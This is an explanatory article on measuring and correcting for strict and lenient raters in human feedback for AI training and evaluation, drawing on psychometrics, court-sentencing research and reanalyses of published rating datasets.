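# Correcting for strict and lenient raters in human feedback on AI

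## Why rater strictness matters when people grade AI

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what those systems produce. A rater reads an answer, a summary or a translation and scores it, or reads two and picks the better one. Developers use these judgments to train their systems and to decide which of several systems is best. But raters differ in how high they grade, and part of the difference is systematic, so one rater will reliably score the same set of answers lower than another. Strictness is the tendency to grade lower, or to approve less often, than other raters would on the same items, and leniency is the opposite. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and attitudes, call strictness "severity". Developers now also use AI models as raters for much of the grading, and these models differ in strictness too.

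Different AI systems are often graded by different mixes of raters, so a system's score depends partly on who happened to grade it. Strictness would matter little if every system had the same raters in the same proportions. Economists have studied a similar problem in courts and patent offices for decades, and several of the methods for dealing with it in AI come from their work.

### Where human judgments enter

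The best-known use of human judgments in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline in three stages. First, a developer takes a language model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on good answers that people wrote. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer to a prompt a single number. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. In this last stage the reward model scores answers in place of the raters, so any quirk it has learned from them can affect the training.

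The standard link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the two rewards affects the probability, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards. Adding ten to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Likewise, a constant that a rater adds to both answers cancels out in a comparison, but it remains in a rating.

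The kind of feedback a developer collects therefore matters a great deal. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, calls the choice between relative rankings and ratings the largest decision in collecting such data. Developers commonly train on rankings. A typical form offers five options, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Developers often also collect ratings of single answers, say from 1 to 5, as extra information, and some turn them into comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one. Differences in strictness don't affect the comparison if one rater scored both answers. If two raters did, the "better" answer may just be the one scored by the more lenient rater. Many applications also collect a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single response, and a demanding user and an easygoing one can give opposite verdicts on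 the same text.

Outsiders can rarely check how much this happens. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that the balance of human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown.

Developers also use human judgments after training, to compare finished systems. These judgments are often ratings of single answers, and the margins between systems can be very thin. One example comes from Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's weekly report on the site, lists the top three models at 1527, 1520 and 1513 points in the ranking for the third week of November 2026, with only two points between seventh place and tenth. On the usual Elo scale, a seven-point lead means that voters prefer the leader about 51% of the time.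 Arena's votes are comparisons, so a voter's harshness does not put any one model at a disadvantage, and the site's rules treat gaps within the margin of error as ties. But a developer who uses ratings to separate systems this close needs either raters whose differences are smaller than the gap or a way to account for those differences.

People who rate AI output may also differ more in strictness than graders in other fields. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, contrast them with the graders of large educational tests, who work in big pools, receive thorough training and often grade as a career. AI developers tend to hire raters through crowdsourcing sites, or through annotation companies that bring in experts for short projects. In a small pool, a few unusually harsh or generous raters can change the results.

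### Strictness, slope and noise

The simplest description of a rating has three parts:

score = quality + rater offset + noise

The developer wants to know the quality. A rater's offset is the constant they add to every score, negative for a strict rater and positive for a lenient one. Noise is random variation from one grading to the next, caused by things like a lapse of attention or hesitation between a 4 and a 5.

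If one rater grades a thousand outputs, the noise largely averages out, but the rater's offset remains in full because it is in every score. The offset can't be determined from a single score either, since a 4 may be a strict rater's score for a good answer or a lenient rater's score for a middling one. Offsets are also only relative. If every rater's offset rose by one point and every output's quality fell by one point, the scores would be the same. Calling a rater strict therefore only compares that rater with the others, and doesn't establish which of them has the right standard.

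Some raters also respond more sharply to quality than others, which calls for one more term:

score = rater offset + slope × quality + noise

The slope is how far a rater's scores move when quality changes by one unit. A rater with a slope of 1 turns a true difference of 0.2 into a score difference of 0.2, and a rater with a slope of 0.5 turns it into 0.1. People who keep to the middle of the scale, a habit Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish discuss as centrality, behave roughly like raters with a low slope. Subtracting a constant from their scores will not restore the differences they flattened. People who discuss strictness usually assume the simpler equation, in which every rater has a slope of 1, but real raters may not fit it.

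### How a ranking flips

Suppose model A is truly worth 5.0 on a seven-point scale and model B is worth 4.8. Lenient raters add 0.5 to every score they give, and strict raters subtract 0.5. Nobody plans which raters grade which outputs, and model B happens to get more of the lenient raters.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Share of ratings from lenient raters (+0.5) | 30% | 70% |
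| Share of ratings from strict raters (−0.5) | 70% | 30% |
| Average offset | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Raw mean score | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The average offset is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.2 for model A and +0.2 for model B. As a result, B, the worse model, wins by 0.2 when it should have lost by 0.2. In general, the distortion equals the distance between lenient and strict raters (here 1.0) times the difference between the two models' shares of lenient raters (here 0.4). In this example the distortion is 0.4, twice the true gap. Any imbalance above 20 percentage points in B's favor would have reversed the order.

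An imbalance of that size can occur even in a well-run study. If half the raters are lenient and the rater for each rating is drawn independently at random, then with ten ratings per model the offsets alone put B ahead about 13% of the time. With a hundred ratings per model, that falls to about 0.2%. But raters usually work in batches. If each rater grades ten outputs from a single model, a hundred ratings per model come from only ten draws, and the chance of a reversal is again about 13%.

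Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, describe the same mechanism in the evaluation of machine translation at Google. Without constraints on who grades what, most of one system's outputs might go to a particularly lenient rater, raising that system's score. Their raters were professional translators who regularly did this work, marking errors as major or minor, yet two of them could give the same material quite different scores. After inspecting the data by hand, the researchers suspected that neither rater was doing the task wrongly, and that one considered errors major that the other considered minor.

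Differences in strictness between raters can be much larger than the differences a study is trying to measure. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three fluent Bangla speakers rate how well emojis from eight AI systems captured the emotion of 290 sentences. On a scale of 1 to 5, the three raters averaged 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, while the best and worst systems were only 0.34 points apart. The identity of the rater accounted for 22.1% of the variation in scores, and the identity of the system for 0.7%. Suppose only the harshest and most lenient raters had done the grading. By the arithmetic of the example above, the best and worst systems would have tied if the lenient rater's share of the ratings had been about 23 percentage points higher for the worst system than for the best.

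The actual study had no such imbalance, because every rater graded every system on every sentence, so each offset shifted the scores of all eight systems equally. The ranking was still fragile. Leaving out one rater changed the winner in two of the three possible cases, which offsets cannot have caused. The raters also disagreed about which systems were better, partly because one of them strongly favored longer strings of emojis, and correcting for strictness does not remove that kind of disagreement.

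There is also evidence that large differences in strictness can leave a ranking nearly unchanged. *LLM Judges as Raters (2026)*, an audit of AI models that score essays, tested whether correcting for severity would change which AI judge agrees best with human graders. The audit's tests were registered in advance. The correction moved a few neighboring judges by one place, and those moves were smaller than the ones random corrections produced. Severity did matter where the score itself counted. The same is true of the invented models above. If the developer releases any model that averages at least 5.0, model B passes and model A fails, and model B would pass on a lenient panel even if it were the only model tested.

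### The precedent of the courts

The same problem arose with judges long before AI. *Individual Differences in the Sentencing Tendencies of Judges* (Gaudet, Harris and St. John, 1933) examined 7,442 cases that six judges in one New Jersey county had sentenced over nine years. The judges rotated, so chance decided who sentenced whom, and over enough cases each judge should have seen a similar mix of crimes and defendants. One judge imprisoned 57.7% of defendants and another 33.6%. Not all six served in the same years, so changes in the kinds of crime coming to court might explain some of that difference. But three of them served together for a period of years, and their overall imprisonment rates were 35.6%, 33.6% and 53.3%. The researchers concluded that a sentence may reflect the seriousness of the crime or the severity of the judge, so research that treats it as a measure of the crime alone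 rests on weak evidence. They also gave an example from grading, in which 116 mathematics teachers marked copies of the same geometry paper and gave it scores ranging from 28 to 92.

It seems unfair for a grade to depend on who gives it. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) quotes Attorney General Robert Jackson, who in 1940 called it "obviously repugnant to one's sense of justice" that a punishment should depend on which judge a case happens to reach. The paper also describes an experiment in which 50 federal judges sentenced from identical files. In one case, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Congress responded in 1984 with a law that led to binding guidelines and narrow sentencing ranges. The paper estimates that the expected difference between two typical judges fell from about 17% of the average sentence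 (4.9 months) before the guidelines to about 11% (3.9 months) in the early years after them. Detailed rules narrowed the gap but left a good part of it, and Riley and colleagues expect much the same of instructions and training for people who rate AI.

Economists saw that differences between judges could also help them study cause and effect. If chance decides whether a defendant gets a harsh judge or a mild one, similar people receive different sentences for reasons unrelated to who they are, which is close to an experiment. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1995, made early use of differences between judges to study which civil lawsuits go to trial. In 2006 Jeffrey Kling, who co-wrote the sentencing study, used the assignment of judges to estimate how the length of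 a prison term affects earnings after release, and later work has followed his approach. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, describe Kling's paper as pioneering and count at least 136 studies with designs of this type, on subjects including bankruptcy, foster care, disability benefits and patents.

### What to do about strictness

Researchers who agree that raters differ in strictness disagree about what to do about it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish propose estimating each rater's strictness with a statistical model and removing its effect from the scores. They accept that preventing the problem is better, but note that a high-quality grading operation is expensive. Riley and colleagues emphasize prevention. They would send all systems' outputs for a given input to the same rater, so that a harsh rater is harsh to every system. They only weakly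 recommend adjusting the scores afterwards, because adjustment helps most in studies that didn't follow their other advice.

A developer can also replace human raters with an AI judge that applies one standard to everything, but that standard can still be stricter or more lenient than theirs. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared AI models with human raters on a collection of hate speech and found systematic differences in severity and in how they used the rating scale.

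Strictness may reflect a difference of opinion, though all of these remedies treat it as an error. A rater who marks down every answer with a small factual slip may care more about accuracy than the others do, and correcting for this removes an opinion about what AI systems should be like. On this view, a developer should keep the differences and decide openly whose standard counts. The economists' approach also keeps the differences, but uses them to measure the effects of approval. When raters are assigned at random, some borderline answers are approved by a lenient rater that a strict one would have rejected, and a developer could use this random variation to find out what the approval itself later changed.

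## Measuring strictness when raters are assigned at random

The most direct way to compare raters is to have them all grade the same items. Sadab and Sakhawat did this in the emoji study, so the gaps between their raters' averages must come from the raters. But three ratings per item cost three times as much as one, and large projects often give each item to a single rater. The analyst then has to estimate each rater's strictness from averages over different items.

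Random assignment makes this possible. If a score is the sum of quality, rater offset and noise, then averaging over everything one rater graded gives

rater's average score = average quality of the rater's items + rater's offset + average noise

When items are assigned to raters at random, every rater gets items of the same average quality, apart from chance differences that shrink as the number of items grows. If one rater averages 3.4 and another 3.9, each on 500 answers drawn at random from the same pool, the second rater's offset is about half a point higher, even if the two never saw the same answer. The same reasoning works for approvals. Chyn and colleagues define a judge's tendency as the probability that the judge makes a given decision, such as releasing a defendant. Under random assignment, the raw share of defendants the judge releases estimates that probability.

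Without random assignment, the first term on the right can differ from rater to rater. Someone on the night shift may get answers from an older model, and a senior rater may get the cases that others found hard. Their averages would be low even if they graded exactly like everyone else. Some assessment panels raise or lower each member's scores until all members have the same average. MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration with confidence*, object that one assessor's items may really have been better than another's. In that case the adjustment takes points away from good work and adds them to poor work.

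Even with random assignment, a rater's average score measures their strictness only on the pool of answers being rated. A rater with a low slope, whose scores change little with quality, will look lenient on a pool of weak answers and strict on a pool of strong ones.

### Comparing raters within a queue

Few platforms run one big lottery. A Hindi speaker gets Hindi answers, a programmer gets code, and people can only grade what arrives while they are at work. Assignment may still be random within each of these groups, and the analyst can then compare raters inside a group. The usual tool is a regression:

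score = group effect + rater effect + noise

The group effect captures whatever makes scores higher or lower overall in a given language, queue or shift. The rater effect, which economists call a fixed effect, is a separate constant for each rater. The analyst interprets it as that rater's strictness relative to the others in the group.

The groups have to match how the work was assigned. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Leniency Designs*, call the variables that describe these groups "necessary controls" and illustrate them with the US patent office. The office sorts applications by technology and sends them to units of specialist examiners. Within a unit, which examiner gets an application is effectively random among those working there at the time, so the controls are indicators for each combination of unit and period. In the simplest case, an examiner's relative leniency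 is their own grant rate minus the rate of the whole unit.

A rater with a high approval rate can still be strict relative to others in the same queue. Suppose rater P approves 45% of answers in a coding queue, where the average is 40%, and rater Q approves 70% in a chat queue, where the average is 75%. Q's raw rate is 25 points higher, yet Q is strict for the chat queue and P is lenient for the coding queue. These comparisons don't show that P is more lenient than Q, because everyone in the coding queue might be unusually harsh. To compare P and Q, the analyst needs a rater who works in both queues. If rater R approves 38% of the coding answers and 73% of the chat answers, P is 7 points more lenient than R, and Q is 3 points stricter. P is therefore 10 points more lenient than Q, provided R is equally strict about code and chat.

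### Testing whether the assignment was random

A platform may say that it assigns work at random and still send long answers to its fastest raters. The standard check is a balance test, which uses a regression to see whether traits the items had before grading, such as an answer's length or the model that wrote it, predict which rater got the item. Under random assignment, they shouldn't, once the regression controls for the groups. If two models each wrote half the pool, a rater with 100 random items should have about 50 from each, with a standard deviation of 5. A rater with 70 from one model is four standard deviations above that, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

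Chyn and colleagues describe two versions of the test. The first regresses the assigned rater's leniency on all the item traits together. It is good at detecting when lenient raters systematically get different items from strict ones, which is the pattern that most harms causal studies. The second regresses each trait on a set of indicators for the individual raters, and it can also detect imbalances unrelated to leniency. The second version is better for measuring strictness, because any skew in a rater's items distorts that rater's estimate.

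Their own example comes from weekend bail hearings in Miami, where judges serve on a rotating schedule. The data cover 91,282 cases and 146 judges, with controls for the type of court, the year and the day of the week. Traits such as age, criminal record and type of charge strongly predicted whether a defendant went free (joint F-statistic of 1,160) but barely predicted the judge's leniency (F-statistic of 1.35, p-value of 0.21). Chance alone would produce a link with leniency at least that strong about one time in five.

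A good result is reassuring, but the test covers only recorded traits. If a dispatcher sends confusing prompts to patient raters and nobody records how confusing the prompts are, the test will miss it. Chyn and colleagues therefore want the argument for randomness to rest mainly on knowledge of how the institution works, with the test as support. Time spent on an item and the length of the rater's comment would be bad traits to test, because the rater produced them. If a platform hands out work in batches, the analyst has to treat the batch as the unit of assignment, as the researchers did with court shifts in Miami.

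### Linking raters through shared items

When the assignment was not random, the analyst can estimate the quality of every item along with the strictness of every rater:

score = item value + rater offset + noise

This model goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who used it for trials of crop treatments, and MacKay and colleagues apply it to panels that judge research and grant proposals. It relies on items that more than one person graded. If one rater gives an answer a 3 and another gives it a 4, subtracting one grade from the other cancels the item's value and leaves the difference between the raters' offsets, plus noise. It therefore doesn't matter why the item went to those two raters, unless the reason is related to how one of them in particular would react to it. For example, if a dispatcher sends poems to the rater who loves them, that rater will look more lenient than they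 are. The many-facet Rasch model, which psychometricians use for the same job, adds a term for the difficulty of each grading criterion.

Two raters with no items in common can still be compared through a third who shares items with both, or through a longer chain of raters. MacKay and colleagues show that, once the average offset is set to zero, the equations have a unique solution only if such chains connect all the raters. Suppose one team grades only English answers and another only Hindi ones. Adding a point to the value of every Hindi answer and subtracting a point from the offset of every Hindi rater would fit the scores exactly as well, so it would be impossible to tell from the scores whether the Hindi raters are strict or the Hindi answers are bad.

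Two raters can be connected through shared items but too weakly for a useful estimate of how their strictness differs. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (Jochmans and Weidner, 2016) works out how the accuracy of such estimates depends on the structure of the network. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.8, comparing two raters on one shared item gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is too large to be useful on a five-point scale. With fifty shared items, the error falls to 0.16. If the raters are connected only through a third, who shares a different fifty items with each of them, the errors from the two links combine to about 0.23. A developer can create strong links by having every rater grade the same fixed set of items, called a calibration set.

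MacKay and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data, with 15 assessors and 3,000 objects scored from 0 to 100. With two assessors per object, simple averages missed the true values by about 10 points. Reducing the error to 6 points took more than six assessors per object with simple averages, but only two or three with Fisher's method. The conditions were favorable because the simulated assessors differed by a constant offset, as the method assumes, and their offsets varied as much as the objects did. The method improves less on simple averages when raters differ less.

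A regression with only rater effects requires random assignment, but raters don't need to score any of the same items. Adding item effects removes the need for random assignment but requires raters to have some items in common.

### Separating strictness from luck

Raters with the same standard will still have different approval rates, because some get better items by luck. The observed rates therefore vary more than strictness does, and the analyst has to subtract the variation due to luck.

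Suppose that many raters have each judged 100 randomly assigned items. They approve 60% on average, and their individual rates have a standard deviation of 0.08, or 8 percentage points. If every rater had the same true rate, 0.60, the variance of the observed rates would be

0.60 × 0.40 / 100 = 0.0024

The observed variance is 0.08² = 0.0064. Subtracting the 0.0024 expected from chance leaves 0.0040, whose square root is about 0.063. So the real differences between raters have a standard deviation of about 6 points, rather than the observed 8.

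Luck creates more variance when each rater scores fewer items. With 20 items each, luck alone would give a variance of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.11, so identical raters would look more different than the raters in the example do. In small samples the subtraction can give a negative number, which means the data contain no detectable difference in strictness.

We can use the same figures to judge how far to trust the estimate for a single rater. True strictness accounts for 0.0040 of the 0.0064, or 62.5%. If one rater's observed rate is 10 points above another's, the best guess is that the gap on new items will be about 6 points. Shrinkage uses this ratio to pull each rater's estimate toward the average. The gap shrank much more in the Miami data. Chyn and colleagues estimated each judge's leniency from other shifts and found that a judge who appeared 10 points more lenient was only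 about 3 points more likely to release the next defendant. They attribute the difference to sampling noise, although they had kept only judges with at least 200 hearings.

A judge's strictness can be hard to measure even with hundreds of cases, partly because the cases came in shifts, and people arrested on the same day may have a good deal in common. Batches of AI outputs raise the same problem. Suppose the 100 items in the example came in ten batches of ten, and a rater's decisions on two items from the same batch have a correlation of 0.1. The variance due to luck then grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, to 0.0046. That leaves only 0.0018 for strictness, a standard deviation of about 4 points. An analyst who ignored the batches would overstate this standard deviation by half.

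A mixed-effects model estimates and subtracts the raters' offsets in one step, by treating them as draws from a common distribution and estimating its variance. In *L2-Bench*, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) fitted one to 1,447 ratings from 221 language-education practitioners, who judged the tasks and scoring criteria of a new AI benchmark rather than answers written by AI models. Stable differences in severity between raters accounted for 27–33% of the variance in the ratings.

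That figure may be too high, because the researchers drew items at random only within each practitioner's areas of expertise, such as assessment or lesson planning, and the model they report has no term for the area. If the assessment tasks were weaker than the rest, the assessment specialists would look severe for grading them correctly. This would inflate the share unless the stricter raters happened to get the better tasks.

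### Strictness that changes over time

So far we have treated each rater's strictness as fixed, but people change as they work. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, checked for this. Two annotators labeled examples, with "annoying" as one of the possible labels, and were given 80 of the items a second time without warning. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the repeats and the other to 67, and few of the changes were into or out of "annoying". The share of recent items that the second annotator marked as annoying was flat within each batch but rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which was labeled on a different day. Because the items appeared in random order, a change like this shifts the overall rate but has little effect on comparisons between kinds of paper.

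AI evaluations often don't have answers rated in random order. If a team grades one model in March and its successor in June, any change in the raters looks like a change in the models. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant rated 620 answers, from ten models to 62 questions, in sessions of at most 60 answers. The researchers varied the order with a Latin square, a scheme that balances the positions in which items appear, so that any remaining fatigue would affect all the models equally.

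An analyst with timestamps can also estimate a separate effect for each rater in each week. These estimates are less precise, since 100 items spread over five weeks leave 20 per estimate, too few in the example above to tell real differences from luck. More elaborate models try to describe the change directly. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that the usual models assume that severity and consistency don't depend on the order of grading. Their model allows each judgment to depend on the item just before it, as when a decent answer gets a lower rating because it follows a brilliant one. It also allows a rater's slope to change smoothly over the sequence as the rater learns or tires. They illustrate it with data from a smell test that include the order of the samples.

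The hardest case is drift that all raters share. If everyone becomes more lenient by the same amount, comparing raters doesn't reveal it, and the overall approval rate rises just as it would if the answers had improved. Commercial preference data are vulnerable to this problem. According to Lambert, vendors deliver in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and developers want judgments on outputs from the latest version of their model. Later ratings are therefore also ratings of newer versions. Hidden repeats can separate drift from improvement, because an answer rated again in week five is the same answer that was rated in week one.

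In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that shared drift can arise when raters who work for long periods under distressing conditions, such as reading prompts about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. They acknowledge that this hypothesis is untested. The public evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labeling, with little on the people who compare AI answers.

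Their arithmetic shows why the effect would matter if it exists. If raters made 20% of their judgments in such a state, and it raised the chance of choosing the more validating answer by 15 percentage points, two equally good answers would split 53 to 47 instead of 50 to 50. A reward model trained on those choices would score the more validating answer about 0.12 higher. Collecting more labels would not help, because the errors all favor that answer. Switching from ratings to comparisons would not help either, because it removes constant offsets but not a change in which answer the rater prefers.

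The paper lists five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with cumulative exposure to distressing prompts, but testing it requires records that only companies and their vendors hold. The other four concern finished models. For example, validating language should be concentrated on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and models trained with different rater pools should differ most on such prompts. These are weaker tests because, as the paper acknowledges, a company might have designed its model to be warm with people in distress. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time once the analyst accounted for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. Random assignment would allow a much better test. If a platform assigned distressing prompts at random, raters with heavy and light recent loads would otherwise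 be alike, and an analyst could compare their later choices on the same kinds of prompt.

### What a dataset has to record

To measure strictness from one rating per item, an analyst needs to know who gave each rating, how the platform chose that person, and when they gave it. A pseudonym is enough to identify the rater. The description of the assignment rule has to specify the groups within which assignment was random, because otherwise the analyst can't tell which controls to include. A balance test on a few recorded traits is a poor substitute for this information. The analyst can use the rating times to check for drift and reconstruct shifts. If the platform sent out work in batches, the data should also show which items were in the same batch.

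Public data on AI feedback seldom include all of this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that preference datasets often include timestamps, less reliably identify raters, and often lack detailed records of how tasks were assigned to them. Lambert names Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference as the largest recent releases of human preferences, but does not present them as exceptions to the general lack of openness. Published evaluations have had similar gaps. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) found 20 papers on image generators that used human raters. Only four gave the number of ratings per image, and none reported how well the raters agreed.

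Some projects do collect the data needed to measure strictness. Edgell and colleagues gave their raters pseudonyms, published the allocation rule and logged 51,975 events on their grading platform. Outsiders could measure strictness from these records only if the release included the individual ratings, which publishing a benchmark doesn't require. Economists who study courts have gone further. Chyn and colleagues put the data and code for their Miami analysis online, so anyone can re-estimate the leniency of its 146 judges.

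## Removing strictness with a rater model

Psychometricians who work on exams usually treat a rater's strictness as measurement error. A mark should reflect the candidate's performance, but if another examiner would have given a higher one, it partly reflects the examiner. Thomas Eckes calls this the luck of the draw in a chapter for the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009).

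Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the clinical exam for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, analyzed 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates. Two examiners watched each encounter with a patient and marked it independently. Examiners' strictness accounted for about 12% of the systematic variation in marks, and candidates' ability for 87%. Strictness was also fairly stable. Among examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates, it correlated at 0.60 between earlier and later exams, although the candidates and the pairings were different. Eckes, in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, likewise found that raters of a German test differed strongly in strictness but were fairly consistent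 in their overall ratings.

Correcting for strictness would have changed the result for only 4.1% of the physicians, with 263 more passing and 156 more failing. *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners*, a follow-up study, points out that each candidate was graded by ten examiners, which reduces the effect of any one examiner. An AI output often has a single rater, so that rater's strictness affects the score in full. The effect can also be much larger. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a 2008 study of a communication exam in which strictness made up 44% of the variation in scores and student ability about 10%.

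Treating strictness as error makes most sense when the instructions define the scores. OpenAI's rubric for rating summaries, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reprint, caps the accuracy score at 5 if a summary contains anything missing from the source, however small. A rater who notices an invented detail and still gives a 7 is misapplying the rubric, and that 7 is hard to defend as a different opinion about what makes a summary good.

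### The many-facet Rasch model

Fisher's model, from the previous section, adds a fixed number of points for each rater. But a rating scale has ends, so a lenient rater can't add a point to a 7, and the step from 3 to 4 may be harder than the step from 4 to 5. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre set out in 1989, deals with this by describing the odds of each grade against the grade just below it:

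log(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = quality − criterion difficulty − rater strictness − threshold<sub>k</sub>

Here P<sub>k</sub> is the probability that a given rater gives an output grade k on a given criterion. The terms on the right are:

- Quality, which belongs to the output and is the number the developer wants.
- Criterion difficulty, which is higher for criteria on which high grades are rare. Full marks for coverage may be harder to earn than full marks for coherence.
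- Rater strictness, which is higher for harsher raters.
- The threshold for grade k, which measures how hard it is to get from grade k − 1 to grade k.

All four are in the same unit, the logit. One extra logit of strictness divides the odds of the higher grade by about 2.72.

Suppose there are three grades, poor, fair and good, with thresholds at −1 for fair and +1 for good. An output has a quality of 1, and the criterion has a difficulty of 0. For a rater of average strictness, the log-odds of good against fair are 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0, so the two grades are equally likely. For a rater who is one logit stricter they are −1, and good is only 0.37 times as likely as fair. Doing the same for fair against poor gives the full set of probabilities:

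| Rater | Strictness | Poor | Fair | Good | Average grade (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −1 | 1% | 27% | 72% | 2.71 |
| Average | 0 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 2.40 |
| Strict | +1 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 2.00 |

The strict rater grades this output 0.40 points lower than the average rater does. For an output with a quality of 4, the difference would be less than 0.08 points, because even a strict rater nearly always calls it good. A rater therefore has a single strictness in logits, but its effect in points depends on the output.

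Software searches for the values that make the actual grades most probable. The analyst can then convert each output's quality back into the grade an average rater would have given it. In the physicians' exam, examiners' strictness had a standard deviation of 0.33 logits, so an examiner one standard deviation stricter than average had 28% lower odds of giving the higher of two neighboring marks.

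### Raters who avoid the ends of the scale

In the example, all raters share the same thresholds. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a version of the model that gives each rater their own thresholds, so it can detect centrality, the habit of scoring near the middle of the scale.

A threshold is the point at which two neighboring grades are equally likely. With thresholds at −1 and +1, an average rater gives an output of quality 0 the middle grade 58% of the time. With thresholds at −2 and +2, that share rises to 79%, although the average grade stays at 2. A rater with widely spaced thresholds therefore tends to avoid the lowest and highest grades, a habit called centrality, while a rater with closely spaced thresholds tends to favor them. Jin and Eckes (2022) place both habits on a single continuum in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish,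 citing Eckes and Jin's *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment* (2021), measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds. They correctly take larger values to indicate centrality, although one sentence in their paper describes the spacing the wrong way round.

The measure can mislead when a rater skips a grade. If a rater hardly ever gives a 6, the step from 5 to 6 looks very hard and the step from 6 to 7 looks very easy. This puts the thresholds out of order and makes their standard deviation large, even if the rater gives plenty of 7s. It could easily happen with OpenAI's accuracy rubric, which describes scores of 1, 4, 5 and 7 but not 6. Disordered thresholds can also show that a scale has too many grades. Sachdeva and Boudol mention that the creators of their hate speech collection reduced a question about genocide from five answers to two because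 the thresholds didn't work for human raters.

### A trial on OpenAI's summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the model on data from an early RLHF project. OpenAI had used human comparisons to train language models to summarize Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each record in the data released with *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) contains a code for the rater and that rater's four scores for one summary.

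The reanalysis covers 6,312 ratings by 15 raters, who scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, or "summarizers". Seventeen were AI models or variants of them, one was the set of human-written summaries that came with the articles, and one copied the first three sentences of each article.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured agreement on the 371 summaries that at least two raters had scored. They used the quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy. These values look worse than the raw agreement (two raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time) because most raters gave so many 7s that they would often have matched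 by chance.

Most raters had strictness estimates near zero. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while Raters 4, 10 and 12 tended to be strict. Rater 10 also had very widely spaced thresholds for many summarizers.

The adjustment changed the ranking considerably. T5, which had been fine-tuned on news summaries, was the best AI model by raw averages. An OpenAI model with similar training came second, and a model trained with human feedback came third. A simpler Rasch-type model with no terms for raters moved the human-feedback model up to second. The full model ranked two human-feedback models above all the other AI models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that severe raters who kept to the middle of the scale, including Rater 10, had graded the larger of the two. They conclude that raw averages might lead a developer to choose the wrong system.

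This is a surprisingly large change. On overall quality, T5 had a raw average of 5.92 and the human-written summaries 5.54, while the larger human-feedback model had 5.25 and the smaller one 4.86. The smaller model had to gain more than a point on T5 to catch up. If lenient raters scored two points higher than strict ones, unequal strictness could account for that gap only if the share of lenient raters had been 53 percentage points higher for T5 than for the smaller model.

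The raters were probably not so unevenly distributed. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. If so, differences in strictness would mostly cancel out of the raw averages, as they did in the emoji study. But this description doesn't fit their counts well, because the 639 articles they report would make 12,141 summaries at 19 per article, almost twice the number of ratings. A count of how many summaries each rater scored for each summarizer would show how evenly the raters were distributed.

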